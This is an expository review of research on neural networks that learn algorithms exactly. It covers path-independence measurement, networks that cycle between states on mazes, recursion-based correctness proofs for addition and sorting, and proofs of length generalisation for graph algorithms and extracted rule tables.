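Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from. A simple example is the rule x → (x + 1)/2. Each step halves the distance between x and 1, so x approaches 1 from any starting value. The rule x → x + 1 is path dependent, because the result always depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

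To measure path independence, they run a network on a problem from its usual starting state and record the final state z. They then run it on the same problem again, starting from the final state for a different problem, and record the new final state z′. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

z · z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

A score of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. They average this over many problems and starting states.

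They also used an optimisation program to search for starting states that would make a network fail. The table shows results for 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit parity problems.

| Network | Usual score | Usual accuracy | Score after the search | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Parity, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
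| Parity, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The path-dependent networks were also trained at smaller depths (8 and 15, compared with 32), so the networks in each pair differ in more than path independence. A second experiment is better evidence that path independence itself matters. Anil and colleagues took 12 training setups for parity and retrained each one with random starting states for about half the examples, or with a random number of iterations. Both changes made the networks more path independent and more accurate, including on longer strings. Penalising path independence reduced both path independence and accuracy.

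The score could be useful because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. On individual parity problems, low scores tended to go with wrong answers, so a user could treat them as a warning. But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state. PI-Net still failed on mazes with loops, even though its training encouraged path independence. The convergence guarantee of Bear and colleagues doesn't ensure a correct answer either.

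### Correct networks that never settle

A path-independent network can end up repeating a cycle of states instead of settling on one, and Anil and colleagues found networks that did this while solving mazes correctly. The states within a cycle typically differed by no more than about 1.5% of their overall size.

Knutson and colleagues measured how often this happens. They recorded the networks' states from iteration 3,001 to iteration 3,400 on 100 mazes of each size, and used a method from topology to count the clusters and loops the states formed. PI-Net settled at a single state every time. DT-Net settled in only 15 of the 100 9 × 9 mazes and alternated between two states in 79. It never settled in the 59 × 59 mazes, and alternated between two states in 98 of them.

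DT-Net nevertheless solved all the ordinary mazes, while PI-Net always settled but got some of the larger ones wrong. Cycling does no harm if the final layers produce the same answer from every state in the cycle. These measurements correct the impression of Bansal and colleagues that their networks converge to a fixed point. They also mean that a program that runs DT-Net until its state stops changing might never stop.

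### How recursion makes a proof possible

None of these tests can establish that a network is right on every input. In 2017, Cai and colleagues were able to prove this for a network because they had trained it to call its own addition routine after each column.

Their network adds two numbers on a grid with a row for each number, one for the carries and one for the answer. In each call of the addition routine, it adds the digits in one column, writes the result, writes any carry in the carry row of the column to the left, moves to that column and calls the routine again. Every call starts from a blank internal state, so the network's behavior can depend only on the current column, the incoming carry and the column to the left, which shows whether any digits remain.

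That leaves a finite number of situations. If the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, apart from the number 0 itself, they can be counted like this:

| Situation | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| More digits to the left | 10⁴ combinations of four digits × 2 possible carries | 20,000 |
| Last column, no incoming carry | 10 × 10 | 100 |
| Last column, incoming carry | 9 × 9, because neither number can start with 0 | 81 |
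| Total | | 20,181 |

Cai and colleagues used 20,181 addition problems for their proof, and the network's steps were correct on all of them. If every call handles its column correctly and passes on the right carry, the whole sum must be correct, however many columns it has. A carry across 1,000 columns only repeats situations that these problems already cover, so the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed need no separate test.

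The network had trained on just 200 sums of at most three digits, so it can't have memorised all of these situations. But the proof applies only to that network, and a network from another training run would need its own check. The list of situations must also be complete, because one missing situation would leave a gap in the proof.

Whether such a list is manageable can depend on how researchers set up the task. For bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, Cai and colleagues first gave the network the values of the items. This made the list of situations too long, so they told the network only which of two neighbouring items was larger, and a single array of ten items then covered every situation. The recursion must also be complete. A bubble-sort network with only one of the three necessary self-calls sorted 10% of arrays of length 4 and none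 of length 8.

A drawback of this method is that the network needs to train on execution traces, which list every command that a correct program gives, including each call to itself. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach would not work for inputs such as images or speech, where there may be too many situations to list.

### Newer proofs for graph algorithms

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) made a similar check possible for graphs. In their network, each node and connection is always in one of a few fixed states, and each node receives one message per step. Distances and other numbers are stored separately and can affect only which neighbour's message a node receives. A node's next state therefore depends only on its current state and that message, so the researchers could check every combination against the correct algorithm.

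They trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested six algorithms on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Every answer was correct with all five random seeds. An older network was also tested on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. On the largest graphs, it got 98.5% of nodes right but never got every node in a graph right.

This network also needed the algorithm's intermediate steps in training, and the correct algorithm determined how many steps it ran for. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks without the intermediate steps, none learned breadth-first search perfectly. The best ones used their k available states to number the first k layers of nodes around the start, which resembles an algorithm on small graphs but fails on larger ones with nodes beyond those layers.

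Other proofs show that low training error can itself be enough. They concern the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeatedly updates each node's distance d(v) from the starting node:

d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + w(u, v) over all neighbours u

Here w(u, v) is the length of the connection, and the node's own current distance is also one of the options. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a network that fits a small, specially chosen training set must approximate a step of this algorithm on any graph. According to *MINAR* (2026), the training graphs have at most six nodes, and a penalty during training discourages unnecessary weights.

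*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar result for K steps of the algorithm, using only K + 1 small training examples. In both cases, the network had a built-in operation for taking the smallest value, so it had less to learn. A network with K layers also performs only K steps, so although it can handle graphs of any size, it can't find routes with more than K connections.

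*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that training can produce exact binary addition and multiplication with high probability. This comes closer to showing that training is reliable than the other proofs do, since they concern networks that have already trained successfully. However, the proof applies to groups of idealised, infinitely wide networks, which need more training examples as the number of bits grows.

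### Proofs with less supervision

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, needed less detailed training records than Cai and colleagues. Their network moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The records come from a correct program, which someone still has to write. They list what the program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal state or how it divides the task into routines.

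Some of their networks, trained on 250 records of decimal sums of up to three digits, could add 5,000-digit numbers. At each length, they tested ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 777 + 888. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s took about 50 million steps, and every step had to be correct.

Even these tests would probably miss a failure on long carry chains. In a sum of two repeated-digit numbers, either every column produces its own carry or none does, so no carry has to pass through many columns. Ten random pairs are also very unlikely to contain a long chain.

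Papazov and colleagues proved that longer tests can't solve this problem in general. No procedure can calculate, for every pair of programs of this kind, a length L such that if the two behave identically on all inputs up to length L, they do so on every input. For binary addition, they built a faulty program that matches the correct one on all numbers within the training range but stops too early on longer ones. The faulty program needs 14 internal states, and the correct one needs 11. The proof by Cai and colleagues is consistent with this result because it depends on the known structure of one particular program.

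The researchers therefore extracted a simpler program from each trained network. In most cases, they recorded the network's internal states, grouped those that were close together, and adjusted the groups until each combination of group and input symbol led to exactly one next group. This gave a finite table of rules. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then wrote eight proofs that such tables are correct on inputs of any length, and the researchers checked the proofs. They cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a program that can simulate any Turing machine that works on binary inputs. A Turing machine is a simple model of a general computer.

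These proofs apply to the extracted tables. For them to apply to the networks too, a network's internal state must never drift far enough to change what it does, even after billions of steps. For one of their designs, Papazov and colleagues express this as

μ > ε + 2ρ

where μ is the smallest lead that the correct action's score ever has over any other action's, ε is the largest effect of drift and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. Their experiments support the assumption that the drift stays within such a limit, but they have not proved it for every length. Someone who needs a guarantee can run the extracted table instead of the network.
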